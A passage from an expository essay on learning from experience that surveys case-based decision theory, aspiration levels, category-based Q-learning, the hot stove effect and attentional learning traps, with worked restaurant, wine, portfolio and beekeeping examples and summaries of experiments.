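Suppose the noodle bar gives a 5 or a 7 and the pizzeria a 4 or a 12, each with equal chance, so their means are 6 and 8. A diner who sets H to the highest payoff so far will eventually get a 12 at the pizzeria. H then stays at 12, above both means, and the diner keeps switching between the restaurants forever, spending 40% of evenings at the noodle bar. Guerdjikova proves that under this rule an agent keeps switching among all acts whenever every act's payoff varies, and she relates the result to investors who trade too often. If the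 diner instead sets H to the lowest payoff so far, H ends up below both means, and the diner settles on one restaurant, which may be the worse one.

She also considers mixtures that give weight β to the lowest payoff and 1 − β to the highest. The diner keeps switching forever if β is small and settles if it is large, but for intermediate values the outcome depends on luck. For example, suppose β = 0.4 and the starting value of 6 counts as an observed payoff. If the first pizza is a 12, H rises to 9.6 and can never fall below 8.8, so neither restaurant will satisfy the diner. If the first pizza is a 4, H drops to 5.2 and stays at or below 5.8 until the diner gets a 12. The noodle bar's mean of 6 is then good enough, and the diner may stay there for good.

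These rules adjust H in response to experience, but they don't bring it to the best mean. One lucky evening permanently raises the maximum, while its effect on an average fades with more visits.

### Whether ambitious people explore more

In the theory, a high aspiration level makes the agent explore. Many organizational theorists likewise expect a firm that falls short of its target to search for something better, but the evidence is mixed. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation*, an undated manuscript hosted by the University of Arizona, cites a 2018 review in which only a little more than half of the studies supported the prediction.

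The manuscript reports four experiments. Participants played a research manager who invested in one of three products in each round and saw only that product's payoff. Each product's payoffs were spread evenly within 10 dollars of its mean, and the three means were 25, 20 and 15 dollars. The experimenters told each participant to beat a previous manager, who had earned an average of either 25 dollars a round (the high target) or 20 (the moderate target). In three of the experiments, the means changed without warning after round 30. The table gives the average number of times participants chose whichever product was best at the time.

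| Experiment | Participants | Rounds | High target | Moderate target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 193 | 1–50 | 29.1 | 26.3 |
| Means change to 20, 15, 25 | 200 | 1–30 | 15.8 | 14.2 |
| | | 31–50 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Same change, longer game | 73 | 1–30 | 17.5 | 14.2 |
| | | 31–50 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| | | 61–80 | 13.8 | 10.1 |
| Means change to 25, 20, 30 | 77 | 1–30 | 16.4 | 13.0 |
| | | 31–50 | 3.3 | 8.1 |

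Before any change, participants with the high target explored less. They also searched more narrowly. In the experiment without a change, they chose the worst product 7.9 times, compared with 9.9 times in the other group. As a result, they earned more, $1,108 compared with $1,083. Once the worst product became the best, they were slower to find it and earned less than the other group over the next 20 rounds, but in the longer game they were ahead again by the end.

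The manuscript explains this by the aspiration level's second function, sorting payoffs into successes and failures. For example, one act's payoffs might be spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 and another's from 0 to 1. With an aspiration level of 1, the better act succeeds half the time and the worse one never does. With a level of 0.75, they succeed 75% and 25% of the time. The difference is 50 percentage points in both cases, but only the higher level makes the worse act fail every time. After two trials of each act, an agent that picks the one with more successes chooses wrongly 12.5% of the time with the higher level and 15.6% with the lower one.

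The results before the change don't contradict Gilboa and Schmeidler. The high target equaled the best product's mean, which is where a realistic H ends up, and an agent with H at that level concentrates on the best act. Ambition in their sense means an H above everything available. The experiments didn't test the effect of pushing H that high, and according to the manuscript, its findings may not extend to that case.

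The rounds after the change are harder to reconcile with the cumulative rule. If an agent in the second experiment had tried each product as often as the average participant had by round 30, its old favorite would have a score of about +71 with H fixed at 20. The favorite's new mean of 20 would not reduce that score, so the agent would keep choosing that product for all 20 remaining rounds. With H at 25, the old favorite would lose 5 points a round, and the agent would reach the new best product after about 13 rounds. The participants showed the opposite pattern, and those with the moderate target found the new best product sooner.

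Participants' actual aspirations may have differed from the targets and could have drifted during play. Participants also knew that the market might change, which gave them all a reason to keep exploring whatever their target. Even those with the high target chose an inferior product in about 40% of rounds when nothing changed. Human exploration can also be modeled without aspirations. *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (Ding, Feng and Rong, 2022) starts from Thompson sampling, an algorithm that chooses each act with the probability that it is the best one given the evidence so far.

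How high a target should be also depends on how it is stated. *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* (Denrell, 2025) presents a model in which greater uncertainty lowers the best target if it is an absolute amount, like the dollar figures above, but raises it if the aim is to outperform a certain number of competitors.

Another approach is to infer people's aspiration levels from their choices. Pape and Kurtz (2013), in *Evaluating Case-based Decision Theory*, wrote a program that chooses by the cumulative score and compared its errors with those of people learning to sort eight objects into two categories. The objects differed in three features, such as shape, color and size, and the sorting rules ranged from simple to complicated. The program best matched the human error rates when its aspiration level was a success rate of 80 to 85%. Pape and Kurtz also found some evidence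 that people began at around 70% and raised their aspirations as they learned, as a realistic agent would after doing better than expected.

An aspiration of 80 to 85% is closer to satisficing than to ambition, because a perfect score was possible in this task. The estimate also depends on other features of the model. With perfect memory, the program learned far faster than people did, so Pape and Kurtz made it forget. In one of their best-fitting versions, it recalled each case with a probability of only 70%. The task also wasn't a bandit problem for the human participants, because they were told the correct category after every guess. They could correct a mistake without trying the other answer, so the experiment can't show whether people's aspirations would rise enough to get them out of lock-in.

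## Similarity between acts and between problems

So far, a payoff has counted only for the act that produced it, and the agent has faced the same problem every period. Most agents generalize. A diner who has a bad meal at one sushi bar may think less of the one next door, and a drinker who enjoys one Bordeaux expects to enjoy another. An agent with thousands of acts could hardly learn without generalizing, but generalizing also lets evidence about one act keep it from choosing another.

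Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Act-Similarity in Case-Based Decision Theory*, extended their theory to cover similarity between acts. If the problem stays the same, the cumulative score becomes

U(a) = Σ s(a, aₜ) [uₜ − H],

where the sum runs over all past periods, uₜ is the payoff in period t, and s(a, aₜ) is the weight of experience with act aₜ in judging act a. An act has similarity 1 to itself. An untried act no longer scores zero, because it takes on part of the record of every act that resembles it.

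### Ruling out an act by its neighbors

Suppose the noodle bar and the pizzeria have each fallen one point short of the diner's aspiration level H. A new restaurant serves both noodles and pizza. The diner gives it a similarity of 0.6 to each of the old restaurants, which have zero similarity to each other. The new restaurant scores −0.6 − 0.6 = −1.2, while the old ones score −1 each, so the diner goes back to an old one.

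Later disappointments don't change this. If the noodle bar's shortfalls add up to D₁ and the pizzeria's to D₂, the new restaurant scores −0.6 × (D₁ + D₂), which is always below the better of the other two scores. The diner never tries it, even if it is the only restaurant that would exceed H. A fixed H between the two best means is therefore no longer enough to lead the agent to the best act, as it was when acts had no bearing on each other.

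In her thesis, Guerdjikova proves a related result for an investor who chooses among three assets, two of which are completely dissimilar. H is above all three means, so the investor would otherwise keep switching among all of them. If the third asset's similarities to the other two add up to 1 or more, the investor stops choosing it after a finite time.

Generalizing from success does not make up for this. If one act has a positive score and the agent has tried nothing else, an act with similarity 0.6 to it gets 0.6 times that score. Success therefore raises the scores of similar acts, but not enough for the agent to switch to them.

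### Acts on a scale

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorems about adjusting H assume finitely many acts and no similarity between different acts. In *Case-based learning with different similarity functions*, Guerdjikova (2008) applied their adjustment rule to agents who see similarities between acts and showed that in general it no longer leads to the best act.

Her thesis works through the case of an investor who divides money between two assets. An act is a number x between 0 and 1, the share that goes into the first asset, and the similarity of two acts depends only on the distance d between them. Suppose the investor has put everything into each asset once, and both times the payoff was one unit below H. The score of an even split, x = 0.5, depends on how quickly similarity declines with distance:

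| Similarity at distance d | Similarity of the even split to each end | Score of each end | Score of the even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − d² (concave) | 0.75 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 1 − d (linear) | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| (1 − d)² (convex) | 0.25 | −1 | −0.5 |

A concave similarity function declines slowly at first and then faster. The even split still closely resembles both failures, so three quarters of each failure counts against it and the investor doesn't try it. A convex function declines quickly at first, so only a quarter of each failure counts against the even split, and the investor tries it next.

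When similarity s is a concave function of the distance between acts, the investor can alternate between the two ends indefinitely without trying anything in between, whatever the size of the shortfalls. If the shortfalls total D₀ at act 0 and D₁ at act 1, the score of act x is −D₀ s(x) − D₁ s(1 − x). This score is a convex function of x because s is concave, and a convex function on an interval is highest at one of the ends. Further disappointments change D₀ and D₁, but the score remains convex.

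This matters because the best portfolio is often mixed, at least for an investor who dislikes risk. Suppose the even split always has a payoff of 8, either asset alone always has a payoff of 6, and the similarity function is 1 − d². The investor begins with the even split and a very high H, in line with Gilboa and Schmeidler's first theorem. The payoff of 8 falls far short of H, so the investor moves as far as possible from the even split, to holding only one asset. H then falls toward the best average payoff so far, which is the even split's 8.

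After ten periods in each asset, with H at 8, each asset scores 10 × (6 − 8) = −20. The even split's own case contributes nothing, since its payoff equals H. The 20 cases from the two assets contribute 0.75 × (−40) = −30, so the even split scores lower than either asset. The investor never returns to it, although it has the best average payoff in memory and H comes from its payoff. Neither asset ever pays as much as H, so the investor switches between them forever and falls 2 short of H each period.

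Occasionally raising H doesn't help either. Without similarity between acts, raising H favors neglected acts because they have few cases to rescore. Here the neglected act is the even split, and the cases from both ends also count toward its score. If H rises to 9, the even split's payoff of 8 also falls short. That shortfall counts fully against the even split and at a weight of 0.75 against each end. Each end's score drops to −30.75 and the even split's to −46, so the gap grows from 10 to 15.25.

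Whether the investor finds the better end depends on the first payoff. Suppose the investor begins with a mixed portfolio and leaves it after one period. Guerdjikova shows that if the mixed portfolio's payoff was no higher than the better end's mean payoff, the adjustment rule leads the investor to that end, with certainty if there are pushes and with high probability if there is only a high start. If the payoff was higher than both ends' means, H converges to that payoff and the investor keeps switching between the ends, and so can end up worse off than after a lower first payoff.

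### Narrower similarity

With the convex function (1 − d)², the investor tries the even split after both ends have failed. If that also falls one unit short, the highest score, about −1.17, is at the splits a sixth of the way in from either end, so the investor tries one of those next. With this function, a disappointed investor tries new splits between the ones already tried.

In her thesis, Guerdjikova analyzes a similarity function that is concave at short distances but falls to zero at distance 1/l, where l is a whole number greater than one. The investor starts at 0 and breaks ties by choosing the act nearest the last one. When 0 disappoints, every act from 1/l upward still has a score of zero, so the investor moves to 1/l. If that disappoints too, the next choice is 2/l, and so on up to 1. With occasional pushes to H, the share of periods in which the investor chooses the best of these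 l + 1 acts tends to one with probability one.

The agent still never chooses the acts between these points, for the same reason as before. With l = 4, an investor whose best portfolio has 40% in the first asset settles on the best of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. The loss is small if payoffs change gradually. If moving a distance d changes the mean payoff by at most L × d, the best of the l + 1 acts has a mean payoff within L/(2l) of the optimum.

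A larger l reduces this loss, but the investor has more acts to try and learns less from each. Letting l grow without bound does not eliminate the loss, because each act would then be similar only to itself, and no agent can try each of uncountably many acts infinitely often. *A note on case-based optimization with a non-degenerate similarity function* (Guerdjikova, 2004) therefore concludes that a fine enough similarity function can approximate the optimum as closely as desired. The 2008 article reaches a similar conclusion by combining convex regions in the similarity function with a modified rule for adjusting H.

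### Pooling payoffs by category

Agents can also generalize by sorting acts into categories and treating all acts in a category as the same. *Learning to Choose with Categories* (Jehiel and Satpathy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who has moved to Paris and is learning which wines she likes. Each restaurant has a different wine list, and there are too many bottles to remember, so she keeps one number for Bordeaux and one for Chianti. Each number is a weighted average of her payoffs from that category and an initial guess, which counts for less as she drinks more.

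In terms of cases, Alice uses an average score with similarity 1 within a category and 0 across categories. She ignores differences between problems, since a Bordeaux counts the same whatever else was on the list. She has no aspiration level. If her current values are v(s), she chooses category s from those available with probability

exp(β v(s)) / Σ exp(β v(j)),

where the sum runs over the categories on the list. The number β is her sensitivity to differences in value. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a high β she nearly always takes the category with the highest value, although the others keep some probability. Jehiel and Satpathy call this Coarse Q-learning, after Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running value for each act.

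If Alice kept a separate average for every bottle, she would eventually learn the mean payoff of each. A category's average is harder to interpret because it depends on which restaurants the observations come from, and that depends on her choices. When she prefers Bordeaux, she drinks it wherever it is available but drinks Chianti only where there is nothing else.

Suppose a third of restaurants offer only Bordeaux, a third only Chianti and a third both. Where both are on the list, the Bordeaux has a mean payoff of 1 and the Chianti 1.2. Where there is only one category, the bottles are different ones, and their mean payoff is z for either category. Let q be the share of restaurants offering both where Alice chooses Bordeaux. In the long run her two averages are

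v(Bordeaux) = (z + q) / (1 + q) and v(Chianti) = (z + 1.2 (1 − q)) / (2 − q).

When z = 0, Alice's experience can confirm either preference. If she always prefers Bordeaux, half of her Bordeaux comes from restaurants that offer both wines, so its average is 0.5. All her Chianti comes from restaurants with nothing else, so its average is 0. If she always prefers Chianti, the averages are 0 for Bordeaux and 0.6 for Chianti. She can therefore settle on Bordeaux even though Chianti is better whenever she has a choice.

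At z = 2, neither preference can last. If she always prefers Bordeaux, its average is 1.5 and Chianti's is 2, so she switches to Chianti. If she always prefers Chianti, its average is 1.6 and Bordeaux's is 2, so she switches back. The category she prefers loses value because she drinks it in the restaurants where it is worse. With a high β, both values converge to about 1.71, and she chooses Bordeaux about 42% of the time when she has a choice.

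| Mean payoff where only one category is available (z) | Long-run preference at high β | Share choosing Bordeaux when both are available |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bordeaux or Chianti, depending on the start and on luck | 1 or 0 |
| 1.1 | Chianti | 0 |
| 2 | indifferent | 0.42 |
| 4 | indifferent | 0.47 |

Here z has much the same effect as a fixed aspiration level. If z is below both of the competing payoffs, Alice can settle on the worse category, and if it is above both, she keeps alternating. Only a z between 1 and 1.2 reliably leads her to the better one. The resemblance depends on z being the same for both categories. Although Alice has no target, her other experiences with a category serve as the benchmark.

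### Why more exploration may not help

A greedy diner who had one bad night at the pizzeria never went back, so the obvious remedy was to go back now and then. Alice, by contrast, tries every available category in every kind of restaurant infinitely often, as long as β is finite.

If z = 0 and β = 10, and she has come to prefer Bordeaux, she still orders Chianti in about one in 134 of the restaurants that offer both. Chianti's mean payoff in those restaurants is 1.2, compared with 1 for Bordeaux, so each of these visits gives her the right kind of evidence. But for each such visit, she also drinks about 134 bottles of Chianti in restaurants that offer nothing else, where its mean payoff is 0. Chianti's average is therefore about 0.009, far below Bordeaux's 0.5.

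To reverse the ranking, she would have to order Chianti in more than 43% of the restaurants that offer both. If she chose at random, the averages would be 0.4 for Chianti and 0.33 for Bordeaux, which is the correct ranking. Jehiel and Satpathy also show that their long-run analysis still holds if the learner adds a bonus to the values of rarely tried categories, as upper-confidence-bound methods do, provided the bonus fades over time.

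Unlike in the exploration failures described earlier, Alice has enough evidence about every bottle, but averaging the payoffs has removed the information she needs to choose. A learner who also knew which restaurant each payoff came from could compare the categories in the restaurants where they are alternatives.

### Self-confirming rankings

The idea of a ranking that confirms itself goes back to 2007, when Philippe Jehiel and Dov Samet introduced valuation equilibrium for games in which a player groups similar moves. In a valuation equilibrium, the player always chooses a category with the highest available value, and the value of each chosen category equals its average payoff under those choices. Categories the player never chooses can have any value that keeps them unchosen. With z = 0, "Bordeaux first" and "Chianti first" are both valuation equilibria.

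Jehiel and Samet left open whether learning leads to such an equilibrium. Jehiel and Satpathy answer this for Coarse Q-learning by examining how a category's average changes when a rival becomes more attractive. Let g(s) be the mean payoff that the learner currently gets from category s. If the value of a rival r rises, g(s) changes at the rate

−β × Cov(payoff of s, probability of choosing r),

where the covariance is across the menus (the sets of available categories) from which the learner chooses s. A rival mostly takes choices away from s in menus where the rival is already popular. If s has low payoffs in those menus, losing them raises its average and the two categories move back toward each other. If s has high payoffs there, its average falls and the rival's lead grows.

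If the covariance is never positive for any pair of categories, the learner's values converge to the same outcome from any starting point. This always holds if each category sometimes appears alone with a high enough payoff and competition links all the categories, directly or indirectly. At high sensitivity, the learner is then indifferent between at least two categories that appear together. This exact indifference persists when the underlying payoffs change slightly, so it does not require a coincidence.

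If the payoffs of categories that appear alone are low enough, several rankings can be stable. When each category sometimes appears alone and each pair sometimes appears together, every category is last in at least one stable ranking, so there are at least as many stable rankings as categories. Under stricter conditions on how often the menus occur, every ranking is stable, so a learner with five categories could settle on any of 120 rankings. Jehiel and Satpathy also prove that each stable outcome has a positive probability from any initial values, so good initial guesses can't guarantee a good ranking, though they make one more likely.

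### Rankings that never settle

The learner's values always converge with two categories but may not with three. One example has categories X, Y and Z and three equally likely menus: X with Y, Y with Z, and Z alone. Y has high payoffs when it appears with X and low payoffs when it appears with Z. Z has high payoffs when it appears with Y and low payoffs when it appears alone.

Suppose the learner first prefers X. It then misses the high payoffs of Y, so Y's average falls and the learner starts to choose Z over Y. Z's average rises because its payoffs in that menu are high. But the learner now also avoids the low payoffs of Y, so the few remaining observations of Y are better and Y's average recovers. The learner returns to Y, including in the menu with Z, where Y's payoffs are low. Z's average falls because most of its observations now come from the menu where it is alone. Y's average also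 falls again, and X regains the lead.

Jehiel and Satpathy prove that for a range of payoffs and menu probabilities of this kind, and for every sufficiently high β, the values and choice probabilities never converge, even though the environment stays the same. Each new payoff changes an average less than the one before, but this only slows the cycle, making each round longer than the last by a roughly constant factor.

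This learner could also become increasingly confident while its values keep moving. A Bayesian who believed that each category's payoffs were normally distributed around a fixed mean would use the same averaging rule, and their uncertainty about each mean would shrink to zero as observations accumulated. But the means are not fixed, because the learner's own choices keep changing the mix of payoffs.

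### The cost of learning with categories

An agent that ranks categories once and applies the same ranking everywhere will unavoidably lose something. To separate this loss from the loss due to learning, Jehiel and Satpathy compare the learner with a fully informed agent who uses the same categories but can rank them freely. In their version of the wine example, the Bordeaux has a mean payoff of 2 and the Chianti 1 where both are available, so the informed agent always prefers Bordeaux. If bottles in the other restaurants have a mean payoff of 0, a learner who settles on Chianti loses a third of a point per period. If that mean is 11/3, the learner becomes indifferent and loses a ninth of a point.

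Giving some observations more weight than others cannot avoid such losses in general, as a second example shows. Two menus are equally likely. In the first, X has a payoff of 0.6 and Z a payoff of 1. In the second, Y has a payoff of 0.4 and Z a payoff of 0. The ranking Y, Z, X produces the best choices, Z in the first menu and Y in the second, for an average payoff of 0.7.

No reasonable estimate of payoffs leads to that ranking. X always has a payoff of 0.6 and Y always 0.4, so the learner eventually values X above Y. It must then choose Z against X with a probability p that is no higher than the probability r with which it chooses Z against Y. Its average payoff is

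0.5 + 0.2 × (p − r),

which is at most 0.5. Changing the value of Z doesn't help, and neither does any reweighting of past payoffs. The learner needs a priority order, and the right order here is different from the order of the payoffs.

In this example, coarse Q-learning also tries Z mostly in the menu where its payoff is 0. With β = 10, the learner chooses Z about 6% of the time in that menu but only about 0.9% of the time in the menu where its payoff is 1, because X is a stronger alternative than Y. The value of Z is therefore about 0.12, whereas it would be 0.5 if the learner tried Z equally often in both menus. As β rises, trials of Z become more concentrated in the menu where its payoff is 0, and its value tends to zero.

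A learner could avoid these problems by keeping a separate value for each category in each menu. With ten categories, that could mean 5,120 values instead of ten, and the learner would update each one only after choosing that category from that menu. Guerdjikova's investor faces a similar trade-off between learning quickly from similar experience and telling different acts apart. Jehiel and Satpathy hold the categories fixed, so their results don't cover a learner who notices the problem and splits a category in two.

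Someone who controls which options such a learner sees can also exploit it. Suppose an online store sells a good product, worth 4 to a customer, and a bad one, worth 0, under the same brand, with each on offer half the time. A competitor's product is worth 3, and shopping elsewhere is worth 2.5. If the competitor's product were always visible and the good and bad products sold equally often, a customer who judges the brand as a whole would value it at no more than 2 and would end up buying from the competitor.

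Suppose the store hides the competitor whenever the good product is on offer. The customer buys the good product every time, which raises the brand's average, and then starts to buy the bad one as well. The brand's average settles at 3, the value of the competitor's product, when the customer buys the bad product a third of the times it is on offer, since 4 / (1 + 1/3) = 3. The customer averages 3 per period, which is no worse than before, but could have averaged 3.5 by buying the brand only when the competitor was hidden. If the store also hides the competitor some of the time when the bad product is on offer, it can sell more of the bad product and push the customer's average down to nearly 2.6.

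## Rejected acts stop producing evidence

Alice keeps ordering both kinds of wine, so her mistakes come from the way she averages her payoffs. An agent that instead avoids whichever act looks worse gets no further payoffs from that act. If it overrates an act, it chooses that act again and the new payoffs bring the estimate down, but if it underrates an act, it chooses something else and the estimate stays too low. Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that this one-sided correction makes learners too negative about the acts they have tried.

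An agent can underestimate an act without dropping it completely. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal (payoff 1) half the time and a bad one (payoff 0) otherwise. A diner goes once, then three more times if the first meal was good, but only once more if it was bad. The diner's expected average is 0.625 after a good first meal and 0.25 after a bad one. The mean of these is about 0.44, which is below the restaurant's true mean of 0.5. The bias would disappear if the diner made three more visits in both cases. Denrell proves that a negativity bias remains in general when learners sample a disliked act less often instead of avoiding it.

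### A greedy choice between two acts

Suppose one act succeeds with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.5. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0. The agent tries each act once and from then on takes the one with the higher average reward, tossing a coin when they tie.

| Better act's first trial | Worse act's first trial | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| success | failure | 0.35 | the agent keeps the better act for good |
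| failure | success | 0.15 | the agent keeps the worse act for good |
| failure | failure | 0.15 | the agent keeps whichever act succeeds first |
| success | success | 0.35 | the agent may try both for a while, and can settle on either |

In the second row, the better act's average is 0. The worse act has already succeeded once, so its average can fall toward 0.5 but never to 0. The agent therefore never tries the better act a second time. When both acts fail at first, the worse one succeeds first with probability 5/12, which adds about 0.06 to the chance of lock-in.

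When both acts succeed at first, lock-in on the worse act is less likely. The worse act's average converges to 0.5 if the agent stays with it, so it eventually drops below any estimate of the better act that is higher than 0.5. An underestimate is permanent only if it is lower than the true mean of the act the agent chooses instead. After one success, the chance that the better act's average ever falls below 0.5 is at most (0.3/0.7)², or 0.18, so this case adds at most 0.06 to the probability of lock-in on the worse act. In total, the agent locks in on the worse act in 21 to 28% of runs.

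The agent in the first row also wrongly rates the worse act at 0 instead of 0.5. This does no harm while the better act is available. It would matter if the better act disappeared and the agent had to choose between the worse act and a third one.

A longer trial period reduces the risk. After five trials, the better act's average is below 0.5 in 16% of runs, and after 25 trials in about 2%. But some risk remains after any fixed number of trials, and each lock-in lowers the expected payoff by 0.2 per period forever, so expected regret is still linear. This assumes that the agent faces the same choice every time, since changing circumstances can sometimes lead even a greedy agent to try other acts.

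### Why the average score can't bring an act back

Gilboa and Schmeidler claim that an agent choosing by the average score V may never retry an act that began badly. They give no example, but the two acts above provide one. Under V, the aspiration level H doesn't affect how tried acts rank. Once the agent has tried both acts, it greedily chooses the one with the higher average, and even occasional changes to H don't make it retry the other.

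With the cumulative score U, the agent can return to the better act. Suppose H is 1, which is above both means. A success then leaves an act's score unchanged and a failure lowers it by 1, so the agent always takes the act with the fewest failures. After the unlucky start in the second row, the better act has one failure and the worse act has none. The worse act fails about half the time, so after about four more trials it has two failures, and the agent goes back to the better act.

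Gilboa and Schmeidler give this as a reason for choosing by U. If H stays high, however, the frequency formula for a fixed H implies that the agent spends 3/8 of its time on the worse act and loses 0.075 per period. The greedy agent loses 0.2 per period in about a quarter of runs and nothing in the others, or roughly 0.05 on average, so greedy choice does better in this example. But if H falls toward the best average, the dissatisfied agent will use its evidence about both acts, whereas a greedy agent that has locked in has no evidence that would correct its choice.

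### When it is rational to stop

Some agents abandon a good act even though they take full account of the value of information. In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild studied a seller that doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each of several prices. The seller is Bayesian, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states of demand and revises them after each customer. It maximizes expected profit over all future sales, giving later profits less weight. Rothschild showed that the seller may never learn which price is best and may settle on the wrong one. Two identical sellers with identical customers could therefore charge different prices forever.

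Suppose an agent knows that one act succeeds half the time. A second act succeeds either 70% or 30% of the time, and the agent initially considers the two rates equally likely. The best policy is to try the second act until its failures outnumber its successes by some number k, and then to drop it for good. Taking the first act provides no evidence about the second, so the agent never has a reason to return to the second. The best k depends on the discount factor, the weight of the next period's payoff relative to the current one.

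| Discount factor | Best k | Chance of dropping the second act if it is the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 3% |
| 0.999 | 7 | 0.3% |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent stops when it thinks the second act has a 16% chance of being better. If it tried that act again, it would give up about 0.14 in expected payoff, which is more than it expects to gain from learning more. Its belief is accurate in that, over many such problems, 16% of the agents who stop will have dropped the better act.

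Those agents are locked in, and each loses 0.2 per period compared with an agent who knew the truth. Yet their policy is hard to call a mistake, since no other policy does better given what they knew and how much they cared about the future. Greedy choice is harder to defend this way. As the discount factor approaches 1, the Bayesian agent's chance of dropping a better act goes to zero, but the greedy agent's stays at 21 to 28% however long it will go on choosing. Its fixed stopping rule might suit an agent with only a few choices to make, but not one with many.

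The Bayesian agent can also stop too early because its initial probabilities are wrong. If it is certain that the second act succeeds only 30% of the time, it never tries that act. Gilboa and Schmeidler argue that a case-based agent is more open-minded because it has no prior beliefs that could rule out the truth. This is an advantage, but a low aspiration level can keep a case-based agent away from an untried act just as effectively. Stopping can also be right for one agent but wrong for a group, as with the customers who read one another's reviews.

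### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and never sits on one again, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, study what they call the hot stove effect, a bias against acts that at first appear worse than they are. They show that an agent that repeats what has succeeded can become cautious and resistant to change, even if it has no dislike of risk or novelty. People usually attribute such behavior to the traits of a person, organization or culture.

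Suppose one restaurant always gives a payoff of 5, and another gives 0 or 10 with equal chance. A diner starts at the second restaurant and stays as long as its average is at least 5. Half of diners leave after the first meal. The rest leave later, because bad meals eventually outnumber good ones with probability one. Every diner ends up at the safe restaurant, although both have the same mean. If the risky restaurant gives 10 with probability 0.6, its mean is a full point higher, but two-thirds of diners still abandon it eventually. The sure payoff of 5 has the same effect here as a fixed aspiration level of 5 under the cumulative rule.

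New acts are also at a disadvantage because their averages rest on only a few payoffs. One bad payoff can push a new act's average below that of an established act, whose own average would hardly change after one bad payoff.

According to Denrell and March, the bias is weaker when agents adapt slowly or imprecisely, or remember less reliably, but such agents are also more likely to persist with poor acts. In the restaurant example, suppose a more patient diner leaves only when bad meals outnumber good ones by three. If each meal is good with probability 0.6, the chance of ever leaving drops from 67% to 30%. If the probability is 0.4, the diner should leave, but takes 15 visits on average to do so instead of five.

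In *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), Denrell develops the theory further and proves that a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about average payoffs, may learn to prefer a certain payoff to a risky act with the same mean and a symmetric distribution. This can happen even if the agent learns optimally, because an optimal learner also stops sampling acts that have done badly enough.

The bias can reverse if a risky act usually does slightly better than the sure thing but occasionally does much worse. Suppose the risky restaurant gives a 6 nine times out of ten and a −4 otherwise, so its mean is still 5. After five visits, 59% of diners have had no bad meal and still prefer it. With the equal chances of 0 and 10, only 31% would still be going. In this example the preference for risk is temporary, because a diner who keeps going will eventually have enough bad meals to leave.

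Denrell's model also implies that people take more risks if they see the payoffs they missed. Diners who had stopped going to the risky restaurant but learned every evening how good its food had been would keep revising their estimates, and some would return.

The evidence for the effect in simple choices is mixed. Biele, Erev and Ert, in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, ran two experiments in which the chances of a good payoff changed over time. Participants were more likely to repeat a risky choice after a win than after a loss, but the typical participant did not become risk averse. But changing odds give people a reason to retry an act that has gone badly, so this is a hard test of the theory.

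False impressions may also last longer when most outcomes are gains. In experiments by Chris Harris and colleagues, published in 2020, participants chose repeatedly between two identical options after a skewed introduction had made one look better. When 75% of outcomes were gains and the rest losses, participants mostly chose the option that had looked better and kept their false impression. When only 25% were gains, they sampled more evenly and corrected it. An agent with an aspiration level between the average payoffs of these two conditions would behave in much the same way, since frequent gains would satisfy it and frequent losses would keep it searching.

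Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, tested gains and losses separately. They showed participants 12 draws from one bag of colored balls and four from another, with the same mix of colors in both, and then let them choose. They found no lasting bias when a draw could bring only a gain or nothing, but they found signs of one, in both choices and estimates of the odds, when a draw could bring only a loss or nothing. The earlier result therefore does not seem to extend to settings with gains alone.

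### Learning traps without bad luck

In the hot stove examples, an agent abandons a good act after bad luck. People can also abandon a good act when outcomes are completely predictable, if they generalize too broadly from a bad one. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, demonstrated this with 101 participants who played beekeepers. On each of 64 trials, participants saw a cartoon bee that varied in four features (legs, wings, antennae and body pattern) and chose whether to harvest honey from its hive or avoid it. Harvesting earned 2 cents if the bee was friendly and lost 10 if it was dangerous. Two of the features mattered, and a bee was dangerous only if it had a particular value on both, such as two legs and a striped body.

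A participant who notices only the legs may conclude that two-legged bees are dangerous. Half of them are dangerous, and harvesting from two-legged bees loses 4 cents on average, so avoiding them all looks sensible. But a participant who avoids them never learns that the spotted ones are friendly. This one-feature rule earns 16 cents per 16 bees, compared with 24 cents for the full rule and a loss of 16 cents for harvesting from every hive. As with Alice's wines, grouping unlike things produces a misleading average, but here the participant also stops sampling the two-legged bees.

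To find out how much the missing evidence mattered, Rich and Gureckis told half of the participants what would have happened at the hives they avoided. All participants then took a test without feedback.

| | Feedback only on harvested hives | Feedback on every hive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in the test | 71.5% | 81.5% |
| Choices that fit a one-feature rule | 83% | 74% |
| Estimated share of dangerous bees (true share 25%) | 35.8% | 28.2% |
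| Participants who named the right two features | 22.9% | 40.4% |

The differences in the last two rows were only marginally significant. Participants with full feedback did not earn significantly more on average, partly because a few of them harvested from nearly every hive. Most participants with full feedback also failed to name the right features, so missing evidence was only part of the difficulty.

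To help isolate the cause, Rich and Gureckis ran simulations with ALCOVE, a computer model of how people learn categories, which gradually shifts its attention to the features that seem useful. The model fell into the trap when it received feedback only on the hives it chose, but not when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly selected hives. It also avoided the trap when the researchers switched off its attention learning, although it then learned more slowly. With full feedback, selective attention improved its performance. The trap therefore requires both selective attention and choices that determine what the learner sees.

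The simulations also suggested two remedies: giving every bee some unique features, so that learners would generalize less, and hiding features at random, so that learners would have to attend to more of them. Within 64 trials, unique features did not help the model much and hiding features made it worse, but both helped after 320.

These remedies failed with human participants. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) reports a series of experiments in which people consistently fell into the trap despite various interventions. *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025) lists unique features, hidden features and random variation in outcomes among the interventions that did not work. Some left the trap as common as before, while others impaired learning so much that participants could not identify any useful feature.

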